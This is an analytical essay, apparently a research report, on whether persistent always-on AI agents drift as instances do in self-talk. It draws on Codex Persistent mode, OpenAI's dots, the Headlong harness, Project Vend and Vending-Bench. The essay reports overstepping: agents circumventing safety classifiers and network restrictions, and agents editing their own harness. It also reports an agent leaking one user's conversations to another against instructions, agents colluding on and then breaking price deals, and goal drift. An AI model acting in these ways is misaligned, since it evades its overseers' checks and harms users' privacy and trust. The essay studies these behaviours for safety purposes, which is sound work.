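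To the user, an "always-on" assistant answers at any hour and remembers what happened last week, but its computer can be suspended most of the time. *Always-on assistants that are asleep most of the day* (Baeke, 2026) describes three that the developer built, each of which runs for a few minutes a day. A cloud service suspends the assistant's computer and later restores it from a snapshot, including any half-finished spreadsheet. Keeping the computer on would mean paying around the clock for a machine that spends 99% of the time waiting for a message.

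Anthropic's design surrounds the model with five parts:

- The event inbox is a stored list of things that have happened, such as a message from the user or a finished background job. One program adds events and another takes them off. If each source called the agent directly, two simultaneous events could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event.
- Timers wake the agent at a chosen time even if nothing has happened. They have to outlast the process that set them. On the agent platform in Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, for example, stored schedules survive a restart but ordinary in-memory timers do not.
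- Memory holds what later runs will need from earlier ones.
- Permissions determine what the agent may do alone and what needs approval.
- The outbox delivers results and questions to the user.

*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes a stock-ordering agent that shows how these components could work together. When a part runs low, the agent gets quotes and picks a supplier. It waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. In Anthropic's terms, the shortage is an event in the inbox, the request for approval leaves through the outbox, and the manager's answer comes back as a new event. A timer can wake the agent if the supplier doesn't reply. If the job took five runs of four minutes each (invented figures), the agent would be running for 20 minutes in 23 days, or about 0.06% of the time.

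This agent persists for weeks, but most of its runs begin with input no model wrote, such as a stock level, a quote or a manager's decision. The supplier may also raise the price or ask a question in the meantime. In this respect, the agent is less like self-talk than a coding agent in the middle of a long turn.

The architecture doesn't guarantee that, though. A timer indicates only that time has passed, so the agent has to look up anything else. An event can also come from another agent, and then the run begins with model output.

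Developers leave agents idle partly to save money, but agents are getting cheaper to run. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark of long coding tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Claude Opus 5, compared with 40% less on typical workloads. Developers who now run an agent only when something happens may soon be able to afford to run it without a trigger, in case there is something to do.

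### Follow-up tasks in Codex and dots

In August 2026 Wired found code for a "Persistent mode" in Codex. According to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), if a user selects this mode, the agent will "continue working until put to sleep". The instructions tell the agent that its work isn't over once it has answered the request, and that it should create follow-up tasks for itself, using past interactions and its knowledge of the user to decide what to work on.

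Persistent mode has sleep periods too. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* (2026), a commentary on the published code, explains that the harness may call the model again without a new request, and that the model should then look for useful follow-up work. Before each sleep, the agent records its goal, recent status, completion criteria and next check time. It checks every one to three minutes while work is active and waits longer when progress is slow.

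The commentary illustrates this with a user who asks Codex to fix an unreliable software test. Codex fixes it and then, without being asked, watches the automated system that tests the whole project. When that system reports a failure, Codex reads the logs, traces the failure to a network fault and waits. Once all the tests pass, Codex tells the user and asks whether to fix two similar problems in the same file.

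The first follow-up task here stays close to the user's request and has a checkable result, but later tasks may not. An agent could go from watching the tests to looking for similar faults, and then to redesigning the test suite. Each task would be a sensible extension of the last but further from the user's request. Under the instructions, persistence doesn't widen the agent's permissions, and the agent needs approval to change anything outside the user's own system. This limits the damage an agent can do, but it can still stay within its permissions while investigating questions that nobody wants answered.

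Frequent checks could also fill the context with near-empty turns. An agent that checks every one to three minutes would make 480 to 1,440 checks a day, most of which would find nothing new. Such input resembles the repeated "hi" that led Claude Mythos Preview to write serial stories, although Codex would have a task. If the agent instead waited two minutes before the first check and doubled the wait each time, it would check only nine times in a day.

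ChatGPT Pulse, a simpler product that OpenAI launched in September 2025, wrote each user a personal briefing every morning. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* reports that OpenAI retired it in June 2026, and that one of its faults was padding briefings with topics users had resolved weeks earlier. Pulse had access to new information about its users, so having to produce output every day may be enough to cause repetition even when a system isn't completely isolated.

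As of 3 September, OpenAI had not released Persistent mode. The option appeared in the menu, but requests to OpenAI's servers still marked it as disabled, and a spokesperson said the company had no plans to launch it soon. The closest product OpenAI has released since is the dot, which *Introducing dots* described on 29 September as an always-on agent. It is unclear whether dots use any of the Persistent mode code.

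A dot has its own cloud computer and browser. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that users set its goals and define what it may do on its own. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) reports that when the user isn't working with it, the dot looks through connected apps for ways to help, using only tools that can't change anything. One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved.

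| Design | What starts the next run | Where the work comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled task in Codex | A timetable that the user wrote | The user's prompt |
| Goal mode in Codex or Claude Code | The end of the previous run, until the agent reaches the goal | The user's completion criteria |
| Dot | A message, a scheduled check or background research | The user's goals, and openings the dot finds in connected apps |
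| Persistent mode | A time that the model chose | The user's request, then tasks that the model chose |

Dots set some of their own work. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers and to Europe, and it plans to turn them on by default for enterprise customers in January (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). OpenAI had at first limited them to its Pro plan, partly because they need so much computing power, and it credits better efficiency for the wider release. A new activity view lets users monitor, stop or redirect background work.

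However, a dot looks for that work in the user's messages and documents, many of which people wrote. The forgotten invoice was a fact about the world that the user could confirm in seconds. A dot that finds nothing useful can stay quiet, whereas an instance in a self-talk experiment has to reply.

### Headlong and the next thought

Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026) goes much further. Headlong is an open-source harness, developed with MIT, that keeps an agent thinking between outside interactions. Its central instruction asks the model "to choose the next thought given your past thoughts". One cycle works like this:

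1. A new entry in the trajectory, the agent's running record of thoughts, actions and observations, wakes the loop.
2. The harness turns the trajectory into a prompt and sends it to the model.
3. The model replies with some reasoning, a script or both.
4. If there is a script, the harness runs it immediately and calls the model again. This repeats until a reply contains no script or sets a marker that the work is final.
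5. The run ends and schedules its own next wake-up. This wake-up becomes a new entry in the trajectory, and the cycle starts again.

A message from a person enters the trajectory as one more observation, and the agent decides whether and when to answer it. The same trajectory holds every conversation, so users don't have separate sessions.

The Laude Institute describes the agent as never asleep, although its cycle consists of separate runs, as in Anthropic's design. Unlike in that design, each run triggers the next even if nothing has happened. If nobody writes to the agent and it runs no scripts, its prompt contains little besides standing instructions and earlier thoughts. This is very close to self-talk, but with one instance instead of two. A Headlong agent can always end this state by running a command or messaging someone, but it has to choose to do so.

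Staff at the Laude Institute spent several weeks with a shared agent called Audel. It came up with its own projects and sometimes messaged people about them unprompted. It reviewed two colleagues' unfinished code and found a model name that should not have been hard-coded. On its first day it sent someone an audit of their eight neglected code branches, then wrote again ten minutes later to correct its count. It often returned to old topics or brought up something it had been discussing with someone else.

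Audel is the clearest example of an agent that sets its own tasks, and the Laude Institute's account mentions nothing like the bliss or endless farewells seen between Claude instances. But the account is a product announcement with a few chosen examples, and it gives no tally of the topics Audel thought about. Audel also worked in a busy team whose messages and code gave it new material. A better test would compare its thoughts on a working day with its thoughts over a long weekend when nobody wrote to it.

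Audel may keep returning to old topics because a colleague's problem remains unsolved, as a helpful colleague would, or because the trajectory is already full of those topics, which could be an early sign of drift. It is hard to tell which without the complete record.

When one user asked about its work with another, Audel would often tell them, even though its users had asked it not to. This shows how strongly earlier material can affect later conversations. An agent with a separate session for each user would at least have to store that material in a shared memory before it could leak.

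Headlong agents can also inspect and change every part of their own harness, and Audel had been working on its own copy of the code. If an agent ran on a version it had modified, its output could change how the harness builds later prompts or schedules later runs. Clearing the agent's context would not undo any of these changes that resulted from drift.

Headlong is alpha research software. The Laude Institute recommends running it in an isolated environment and setting a spending limit because the agent runs continuously. Headlong makes the third premise more plausible because its core needs fewer than 10,000 lines of code, but it is not evidence that companies want such agents for ordinary work.

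### Teams of instances

When agents work in a team, much of the text each one reads can be written by models, even if a person set the task. In a common design, a lead agent, or orchestrator, divides a job, sends each part to another instance and combines the results. The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes Anthropic's tests of two such arrangements on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents must rebuild a finished program using the program itself and its documentation, but not its source code.

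In the first arrangement, five equal agents worked at the same time. All five saw the full task description, and each had its own copy of the project and could share code. An agent could message its teammates, and the harness inserted the message after each recipient's next tool result. An agent could also wait for a message, in which case the harness stopped calling the model until one arrived.

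The second arrangement started with a lead agent, which could create any number of subagents. The lead wrote instructions for each one and could continue working while they ran. A subagent received these instructions but not the original task. It could message any other agent, and its final response went to the lead as a message. The subagent then stayed idle until the lead gave it a new task.

The five-agent team passed an average of 60% of the hidden tests in half the time a single agent needed. The lead agent with subagents took longer than the team to reach 60% but had the highest final score. Both setups used more text than a single agent to reach a given score. Nearly all the text came from instances of one model, because the backup model for refused requests completed less than 1% of turns.

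Anthropic published scores, times and token counts for these runs, but not the share of each agent's input that other instances wrote. The invented figures below show how that share could differ between agents on one team. The lead in this example mostly coordinates and runs few commands itself.

| Share of the context | Self-talk instance | Subagent | Lead agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and messages from other instances | 50% | 5% | 40% |
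| Files that other instances wrote | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| The agent's own earlier output | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Task description, documentation and program output | Almost 0% | 35% | 10% |

Other instances wrote half of the lead agent's context, the same share as in self-talk, and a quarter of the subagent's. Most of that quarter comes from files, so counting only messages would miss it.

These shares don't measure influence very well. The subagent's instructions may take up only 1% of its context, but they are its only source of information about the goal. If the lead omits the requirement that the program also run on old computers, test output from a new one won't reveal it. The five-agent team avoids this problem because every agent can reread the original task.

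The lead, by contrast, reads model-written reports that also carry information from the computer if they are accurate, such as a report that all 40 parser tests pass. A lead that reads ten of these has more contact with the outside world than an instance reading a sonnet. But if the lead never reruns the tests, it can't tell a true report from a false one, and it will base its next instructions on both.

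Unlike the instances in a self-talk experiment, Anthropic's agents could wait in silence, and a subagent's work ended with its final report. The agents could also compare their program with the original at any time. The good results are therefore evidence that instances can cooperate productively on work that can be checked, but little evidence of how a team would do if it discussed strategy for a week.

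Ordinary developers can now build such teams without writing a harness. Anthropic added memory to its hosted agent platform in April 2026 and multi-agent coordination in May, according to the documentation page *Claude Managed Agents*.

### Memory as a carrier of drift

A new session removes whatever drift depended on the old context. Two instances stuck in a loop of goodbyes would have no messages left to answer if the harness restarted both with empty contexts. Persistent agents get such a restart every time they begin a fresh session, so sleeping between sessions limits drift as well as saving money. But persistent agents also need memory, which can bring the drift back.

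How much this matters depends on how much drift gets through. Suppose each session adds one unit of drift, and memory passes on a fraction *m* of what has built up by the end of the session. Drift at the end of a session then settles where

*P* = *mP* + 1, which gives *P* = 1/(1 − *m*).

If each session adds one unit of drift and none carries over, every session ends with one unit. If memory passes half of the drift on to the next session, drift settles at 2 units, and if it passes on nine-tenths, at 10. If memory passes on all of it, drift grows by one unit per session without limit, just as it would if the agent never started afresh. These numbers are invented and assume that nothing else pulls behaviour back, but they show why short sessions with selective memory are safer than short sessions alone.

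What the agent stores also matters. Suppose the stock-ordering agent receives one late delivery and writes in its memory that the supplier is unreliable. In later sessions it reads the note and orders elsewhere, so it gets no new deliveries that could show the note is wrong. Starting with a fresh context doesn't help, because the note is part of that context. If the agent had stored the date and length of the delay instead, it could later decide that one late delivery two years ago isn't a reason to avoid the supplier.

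Keeping the original record is one way to limit the problem. Anthropic's Managed Agents platform stores the session log outside the context window, and the agent can read selected parts of it, such as the events leading up to a particular moment. The log preserves outside input that a summary may have left out or distorted. But an agent has no reason to check the log when a note is wrong but confidently worded.

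Some harnesses also let a model rewrite the agent's memory. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* describes a routine in leaked Claude Code source that starts a subagent to consolidate memories every 24 hours, once five sessions have accumulated. New sessions add new material, but an old note may be rewritten many times without anyone checking it against the events it describes. Chain drift could therefore build up in the memory even if the agent does ordinary work all day.

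The checkpoint in Persistent mode has a similar weakness if the agent restates the goal each time it goes to sleep. Tacheny's experiments suggest that meaning can stay stable through repeated paraphrasing, so restating the goal won't necessarily change it. Copying the user's exact words into every checkpoint would be safer and takes almost no extra effort.

### When persistence moves towards self-talk

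Persistence alone does not recreate self-talk. The stock-ordering agent could work for years without approaching it, because it has a clear task, a delivery to check and new information from suppliers and managers. A Headlong agent that nobody writes to could come close to self-talk in an evening. How long an agent runs and whether a product is labeled "always-on" are therefore both poor measures of the risk, and the label is the less reliable of the two.

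An agent moves closer to self-talk when it sets its own tasks and reads input written by models. It may replace a goal that someone cares about with one that no person has judged worthwhile, and it may rely on a report or memory note instead of checking the evidence. These problems are more serious in agents that persist, because a poor choice of task or a mistaken note can affect months of later work.

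The third premise is partly true of current products. Dots find some of their own work, and lead agents may read mostly what other instances have written, but both usually work toward a person's goal and have a way to stop. The designs that remove these features were still in testing or research in the summer of 2026.

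## Whether agents drift when they have a job to do

The fourth premise is that the six self-talk conditions cause the drift in self-talk, and that similar drift appears wherever those conditions hold. A job usually removes some of the conditions but not others, so working agents can show which ones matter.

### Audits of Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran automated audits in which another model tried to draw out bad behaviour. Opus 4 had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, but in about 13% of the audits it still entered the spiritual bliss state within 50 turns. In one audit, it began by planning a criminal network, later remarked that understanding the system had fulfilled its purpose, and ended with Zen-like lines about a gateless gate.

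In free conversation, more than half of the pairs of instances had reached the theme of cosmic unity by turn 30. This outcome was nearly four times as common as in the audits, if not more, even though the audits allowed more turns for it.

Outside input can't explain the difference, because a model wrote nearly everything Opus 4 read. People supplied ideas for scenarios, but Bowman wrote in a thread on X about the release that the auditor composed Opus 4's system prompt and simulated the results of its tool calls. About seven in eight audits still didn't reach bliss. A partner that keeps asking for something specific seems to be enough to prevent this ending most of the time, even if that partner is a model. The auditor was also adversarial and had reduced safeguards, so the task may not be the only reason.

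Some of the 13% may have happened after the auditor had finished its task. The audits ran for a fixed number of turns, and Bowman explained that an auditor that had finished its assignment would start talking to Opus 4 more openly. Some of these conversations then moved through gratitude and awe to joyful proclamations. For example, if the auditor finished early in 15% of audits and nearly nine in ten of those went on to bliss, that would account for the whole 13%.

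When Bowman and Fish gave instances a subject to discuss, they likewise saw bliss follow a natural stopping point. The audits are therefore better evidence about what happens after a job than during one. If the harness keeps calling a model that has nothing left to do, the behaviour seen in self-talk can return. Ending the run when the work is finished would prevent that.

### Two shop agents overnight

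Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claudius, an agent based on Claude, ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices with support from Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in real and simulated businesses. In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial requests. The two agents were instances of the same model and discussed strategy in their own Slack channel.

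Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". In the exchange that Anthropic published, the agents congratulate each other on an ultimate, final achievement in increasingly grand terms. They still discuss the business, reporting $527 in revenue alongside an "infinite pipeline" across four continents. A footnote links the episode to the bliss state in Claude Opus 4.

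The change was clearly cumulative, and nearly all the self-talk conditions held at night. Customers asked for products, haggled and complained during the day, but they would have sent few such messages at night. The agents' model, instructions and targets stayed the same, so the contrast between day and night is the closest thing to a natural experiment on outside input. But Anthropic doesn't say how many nights the agents talked like this, or whether they ever did so during a busy afternoon.

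Seymour Cash's grand style may also have contributed. Even an ordinary message about targets ended by telling Claudius to "Build the empire". Two agents with a habit of lavish praise might escalate in any long private conversation. Pressure is an unlikely cause, because nobody was pushing them to adopt another goal. Saved notes could have prolonged the mood by carrying the same language into the next day's context. In the first phase, Anthropic gave Claudius note-taking tools because the shop's full history would not fit in its context, and one of the overnight messages mentions 27 notes recording the "ultimate journey".

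Anthropic eventually stopped the rambling with firmer prompts. The agents still had quiet nights and a partner based on the same model, so those conditions were not enough to cause rambling under the new instructions. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 during this phase may also have helped, since the bliss ending is absent from Anthropic's self-talk results for models from the 4.5 generation onward.

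The shop became more profitable over the same period, and weeks with a negative margin became rare. Using two instances of one model probably did more harm through ordinary decisions than through strange conversations. Seymour Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic notes that Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

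### Escalation when a task is blocked

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines run by agents in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 human users. Many of the models used grandiose language that seemed to intensify as they interacted with themselves and each other, which Andon Labs calls escalation. In extreme cases, agents perceived such urgency that they stopped using their tools efficiently.

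In one episode, customers wanted refunds that only Andon Labs' staff could issue, and the staff did not respond for some time. In its reasoning, the manager agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, wrote at length in capital letters about a nuclear payment apocalypse. It also created many almost meaningless notes and tasks.

This agent was getting outside input, since customers kept writing to it, but it could do nothing to move the task forward. Each time it reviewed the blocked refunds, it added another alarming entry to its own context. The six conditions don't include a blocked task, but any agent that needs a person's approval can end up with one.

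The agents' language was much more extreme than their actions. They talked of empires, but Andon Labs saw no matching attempt to seize power, and over several months it never saw an operations agent try to overrule or bypass the manager. The agents were arranged much like those in the shop Andon Labs helped run at Anthropic. The two reports probably describe some of the same agents, so they are not independent evidence.

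Other failures in the vending business look like drift but have a simpler explanation. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 after customers who wanted to exploit it had led it, one request at a time, far from its goal of making a profit. Andon Labs found that reminders about profit and feasibility from staff or well-meaning customers could bring agents back on track.

### Breakdowns in Vending-Bench

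Simulations show more clearly how a breakdown starts. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine with $500 in cash and a $2 daily fee. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and its context held only the last 30,000 tokens. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates are mainly of historical interest.

Most breakdowns began with the same small mistake. An agent ordered goods and received an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it tried to stock the machine before the goods had arrived and got an error. It could have checked again later in the day, but it treated the error as a serious problem and tried to solve it.

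In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed and announced that it was closing. It then noticed that the simulation was still charging the daily fee, and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. When the harness prompted it to continue its mission, it replied in message 391 that the business was dead and that this was its final response. The run continued to message 1,076, so nearly two-thirds of it came after the agent had tried to stop. In those later messages, the agent invented crime records, issued a notice that the business was physically impossible, and described its own silence.

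In this case, the mistake came before the self-talk conditions. When the agent stopped using its tools, it cut itself off from most outside input, and the harness prevented it from finishing. An agent can therefore create these conditions itself in the middle of a well-defined job.

Recovery was rare but possible. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed, followed by hundreds of messages complaining of existential dread. Eventually it worked out from the date on an email it had already seen that its goods had arrived, and it went back to selling. The email had been available for some time, so access to outside input doesn't help unless the agent looks at it again.

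Backlund and Petersson considered whether the agents failed because their context was full. Across nine models, they found a correlation of only 0.167 between the average day when sales stopped and the average day when the context filled up. But this figure depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and didn't fill its context until day 111. Without it, the correlation calculated from the published averages is 0.81. The low correlation therefore can't rule out full context as the cause of the failures, though the higher one doesn't show causation, because a model that sends more messages per simulated day will tend to reach both points earlier.

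Other results count more clearly against the idea that agents fail because their context fills up. On average, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its context was full, and GPT-4o mini did worse when Backlund and Petersson gave it a larger context. When they removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, sales didn't rise, and the agent seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. Some pressure from the environment may help keep an agent working.

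Newer models have coped with harder versions of the test. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a business that runs for a full simulated year and must deal with adversarial suppliers. Petersson's conference talk *Vending-Bench* (2026) lists 2,000 turns for this version and 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks he compares. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could email one another under pseudonyms. Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

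An agent that breaks a price agreement to win sales is behaving badly, but it is still trying to make money. The contest suggests that agents can exchange messages with other models for a simulated year and keep working on the business, at least while sales results keep coming in. But final balances are a coarse measure. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a related benchmark, points out that they reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails, and an average can hide a run that collapsed.

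### Goal drift in simulated fund managers

An agent with a clear job may also abandon it because other material in its context supports a different goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this with agents that managed a simulated investment fund. The instructions told an agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies in its portfolio, while it received news stories and stakeholder emails that supported the other goal. In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue the other goal for up to 64 trading quarters and then switch back.

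The results for individual models are now dated. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when continuing its own runs, never drifted in its purchases across 240 quarters. The tests of what causes drift are more useful. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of equal length, most drift scores fell substantially, so length alone was not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of replies.

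The researchers attribute drift to agents copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Of the conditions for self-talk, this requires only that earlier output is carried forward, which is true of almost every agent. They call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The test is also extreme, since an agent that copies random strings can't use its tools and automatically gets the maximum score.

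*Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the experiment with newer models and a different score:

*G<sub>t</sub>* = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*S<sub>t</sub>* − *M<sub>t</sub>*)/*T<sub>t</sub>*.

*S<sub>t</sub>* is the amount invested in stocks that fit the assigned goal, *M<sub>t</sub>* the amount in stocks that conflict with it, and *T<sub>t</sub>* the total budget. If the agent invests everything, the score is the share of its money in the conflicting stocks. Unlike the cumulative 2025 score for purchases, this score returns to zero when an agent corrects its portfolio.

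Over 30 quarters of pressure, every model except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift. The newer models did less well when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. In another test, the inherited history covered 32 quarters spent on a temporary goal and ten more after the agent should have switched back. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters.

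These models were much better at avoiding drift than at correcting drift already in their context. Their failures were often partial. After the longer history, most identified the right goal and spent new money accordingly, but didn't sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. That looks more like unfinished work than a change of goal. Unclear instructions also contributed, since GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when its prompt stated that the budget included existing holdings.

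The models recovered better in a second setting, where they sorted a queue of emergency patients. When they took over from an agent that had drifted under pressure, only Qwen3-235B drifted notably. This task was simpler, with fewer tools and a clear rule for sorting patients. An inherited pattern may be easier to abandon when the correct next step is obvious.

A model's own history can have the same effect as another model's. After the models had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the experimenters rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new goal when it could reason before answering. No new message announced the change, so the models that kept pursuing profit may have missed it.

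Many companies use cheap models for routine steps and stronger ones for difficult steps, which creates similar handovers. Even if the stronger model is reliable when it starts from the user's request, it might continue a mistake the cheaper one made.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested for drift in more realistic work by giving models multi-step programming tasks in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with a constraint to obey throughout. The models were much more likely to violate the constraint in one direction than the other. The study lists the model's own values, adversarial pressure and accumulated context as likely factors. Only accumulated context clearly corresponds to one of the self-talk conditions, so these violations can't all count as evidence for the fourth premise.

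### Failures that developers report

The failures that developers report from monitoring their agents mostly involve agents going too far to finish a task, rather than losing interest in it. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 5 in use inside the company and caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, about the same rate as for Claude Mythos 5. The agent was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. If agents with more autonomy often lost interest in their tasks, developers who monitor them should be finding examples of that too.

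OpenAI's 2026 incident disclosures suggest something similar. OpenAI has said that over-persistence, where an agent keeps pursuing its assignment when it should stop or ask, might explain some of the incidents, but that it has no fully satisfying explanation.

A small risk per completion can add up over a long job. If each completion is one model call and the calls are independent, a job with 121 calls and a risk of exactly 0.01% per call would have a 1.2% chance of at least one such incident. The true figure is lower because 0.01% is an upper limit. Even a lower risk could matter to a company that runs thousands of jobs a day.

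Over-persistence, in which an agent holds to its task too firmly, differs from the drift that the forecast describes because a self-talk instance has no task. Longer unattended runs could make over-persistence worse by giving an agent more obstacles to work around, but an agent without a task would not have this problem.

These reports are only weak evidence that drift is rare. A monitor that looks for broken rules will catch an agent that bypasses a network restriction. It may miss two agents that spend the night congratulating each other, or one that works for hours on an unimportant part of a program, because neither behavior breaks a rule.

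### Whether the conditions start drift or let it continue

The cases met different self-talk conditions:

| Condition | Opus 4 audits | Shop agents at night | Vending-Bench after the agent gives up | Simulated fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside input | Nearly met | Nearly met | Mostly met | Not met |
| No set task | Met once the auditor finished | Not met | Not met, though the agent considered the task over | Not met |
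| No checkable result | Mostly met | Partly met: few new sales to check | Not met | Not met |
| No stopping rule | Met up to the turn limit | Met | Met up to the message limit | Not met: a fixed number of quarters |
| Same model as partner | Unclear | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Earlier output carried forward | Met | Met | Met | Met |

Project Vend is the most persuasive evidence that the drift seen in open-ended self-talk carries over to agents with a job. The agents had sales targets, tools and real customers, yet they ended up in an exchange much like the self-talk of the same generation of Claude models. A few quiet hours seem to have been enough to cause this. Persistent agents will have many such lulls, since quiet nights, unanswered requests and finished tasks are normal in a long job.

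Another Andon Labs experiment offers weaker support. According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, four models began with the same prompt and $20 each, and the results ranged from competent to unhinged. A radio host has a job, but it has no natural end and no test of whether a broadcast was good. The differences fit the finding that where a conversation ends up depends on the model, but with one station per model, they could also be due to chance.

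There are good reasons to doubt that such cases will become common. Two instances talked through the night on a private channel that Anthropic had set up, but most persistent agents stop when they have nothing to do, and few companies would keep paying for agents to praise each other overnight. Firmer prompts, perhaps with help from a newer model, solved the problem. Recent models also stayed on task through long simulations, despite outside pressure in one and messages from rival agents in another. Most of the Vending-Bench breakdowns started with a misunderstanding about deliveries, a mistake better models should make less often.

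The fourth premise is too strong. In the simulated fund, inherited drift persisted despite a task, outside input and checkable results. In the audits, a model stayed on task with almost no outside input. All the cases better fit the narrower claim that the self-talk conditions remove whatever would correct an existing habit or mistake, so that habit or mistake can grow. Claudius and Seymour Cash had a habit of lavish praise, the manager agent had a refund it could not issue, and the older Vending-Bench agents had a false belief about a delivery.

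If the narrower claim is right, more capable models should drift less as a result of mistakes, because they make fewer of them. Drift that comes from habits may not decline in the same way, since retraining can replace one habit with another.

### Removing outside input step by step

An experiment could test this by gradually removing the outside input from one pipeline. Two instances of a model could manage a simulated shop and set its prices every day. The shop would restock itself so that the agents never faced a blocked task. Customer messages would be recorded from real people, and a program would calculate sales. Both would count as outside input, unlike the supplier emails in the original Vending-Bench, which a model writes.

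| Version | Customer messages | Competitors' prices | Sales figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daily | Daily | Daily |
| 2 | None | Daily | Daily |
| 3 | None | None | Daily |
| 4 | None | None | Weekly |
| 5 | None | None | None |

The model, its instructions and the number of model calls would stay the same in every version. In half the runs, the experimenters would plant a mistake early on, such as a note saying that customers never buy drinks. They would measure how often the agents took useful actions, how much new content their messages contained and whether the agents still treated the false note as true.

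If the fourth premise is right, drift will increase from version 1 to version 5, even in runs without a planted mistake. If drift appears only in version 5, a single regular source of outside input is enough to prevent it, and few real pipelines are at risk. If drift increases only in runs with the mistake, outside input matters because it corrects errors. If drift is similar in all the versions, the task and instructions determine how much agents drift, and the forecast loses its main support.

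Such an experiment needs many more runs than agent benchmarks usually have. Suppose 5% of runs drift in version 1 and 20% in version 5. Detecting that difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 75 runs of each version. Testing five versions, each with and without the mistake, would take about 750 runs. Vending-Bench 2 averages five runs per model. If 20% of runs drifted, there would be a one-in-three chance that none of those five did.

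The experimenters could separate the effects of the other conditions by running a few more versions of the experiment. One would replace one of the instances with a different model, and another would let the agents end the day's discussion at any time. If letting them end the discussion stopped most of the drift, developers could prevent it with a few lines of code in the harness.

The last step would be to restore all the outside input and watch the agents for another simulated month. If they went back to normal, restoring input such as sales figures would be enough to reverse the drift. If they did not, an operator would also have to clear the context and check the notes the agents had written while they were cut off.

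## Deployment trends to watch

Such an experiment would show how agents respond when outside input disappears. Separately, the companies running agents could use a few counts from their logs to check whether real deployments are moving in that direction.

### Seven indicators

| Indicator | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Outside share | Tokens of outside input ÷ all tokens that enter the context |
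| Longest gap | Most model calls between one outside input and the next |
| Self-set tasks | Tasks the agent set itself ÷ all tasks it started |
| Checked outputs | Outputs that a test or a person checked ÷ all outputs |
| Interventions | 100 × human interventions ÷ actions |
| Carried-over context | Tokens from earlier sessions ÷ all tokens that enter the context |
| Same-model partners | Partners that run the same model ÷ all partners that sent the agent a message |

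Models process text in word fragments called tokens. The totals include the agent's own output, because the harness sends it back with the next call. Each piece of text counts once, when it enters the context. Otherwise a 20,000-token manual that the harness resends with 100 calls would count as 2 million tokens of outside input, and the outside share would stay high even if nothing new arrived.

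Two examples with invented numbers show the calculation. A coding agent takes in 1.2 million tokens, of which 900,000 are outside input, such as test results and human-written code. Its outside share is 900,000/1,200,000 = 0.75. A self-guided loop takes in 2 million tokens, of which 100,000 are outside input, so its outside share is 100,000/2,000,000 = 0.05.

The outside share doesn't measure how long the loop runs without outside input. Suppose the loop writes 2,000 tokens per call, so its 1.9 million tokens of model-written text take 950 calls. The longest gap between outside inputs is 10 calls if they arrive in 95 evenly spaced messages, but 950 calls if they all arrive at the start. The outside share is 0.05 in both cases.

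A low outside share is not always a bad sign, because a correction can be very short. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to rewrite it so that a computer can verify every step. A proof checker can reject a step in a few words, so the agent in a run like this could write nearly all of its own context and still be far from self-talk.

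A task is self-set if no person requested or approved it before the agent started. Steps needed to complete a request don't count. *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, an engineer's blog post, describes orchestrators that turn a backlog or issue tracker into continuous work, with people stepping in only when something fails. The share of self-set tasks is zero if people wrote the backlog, but it could approach 100% without any change to the harness if agents also file the issues.

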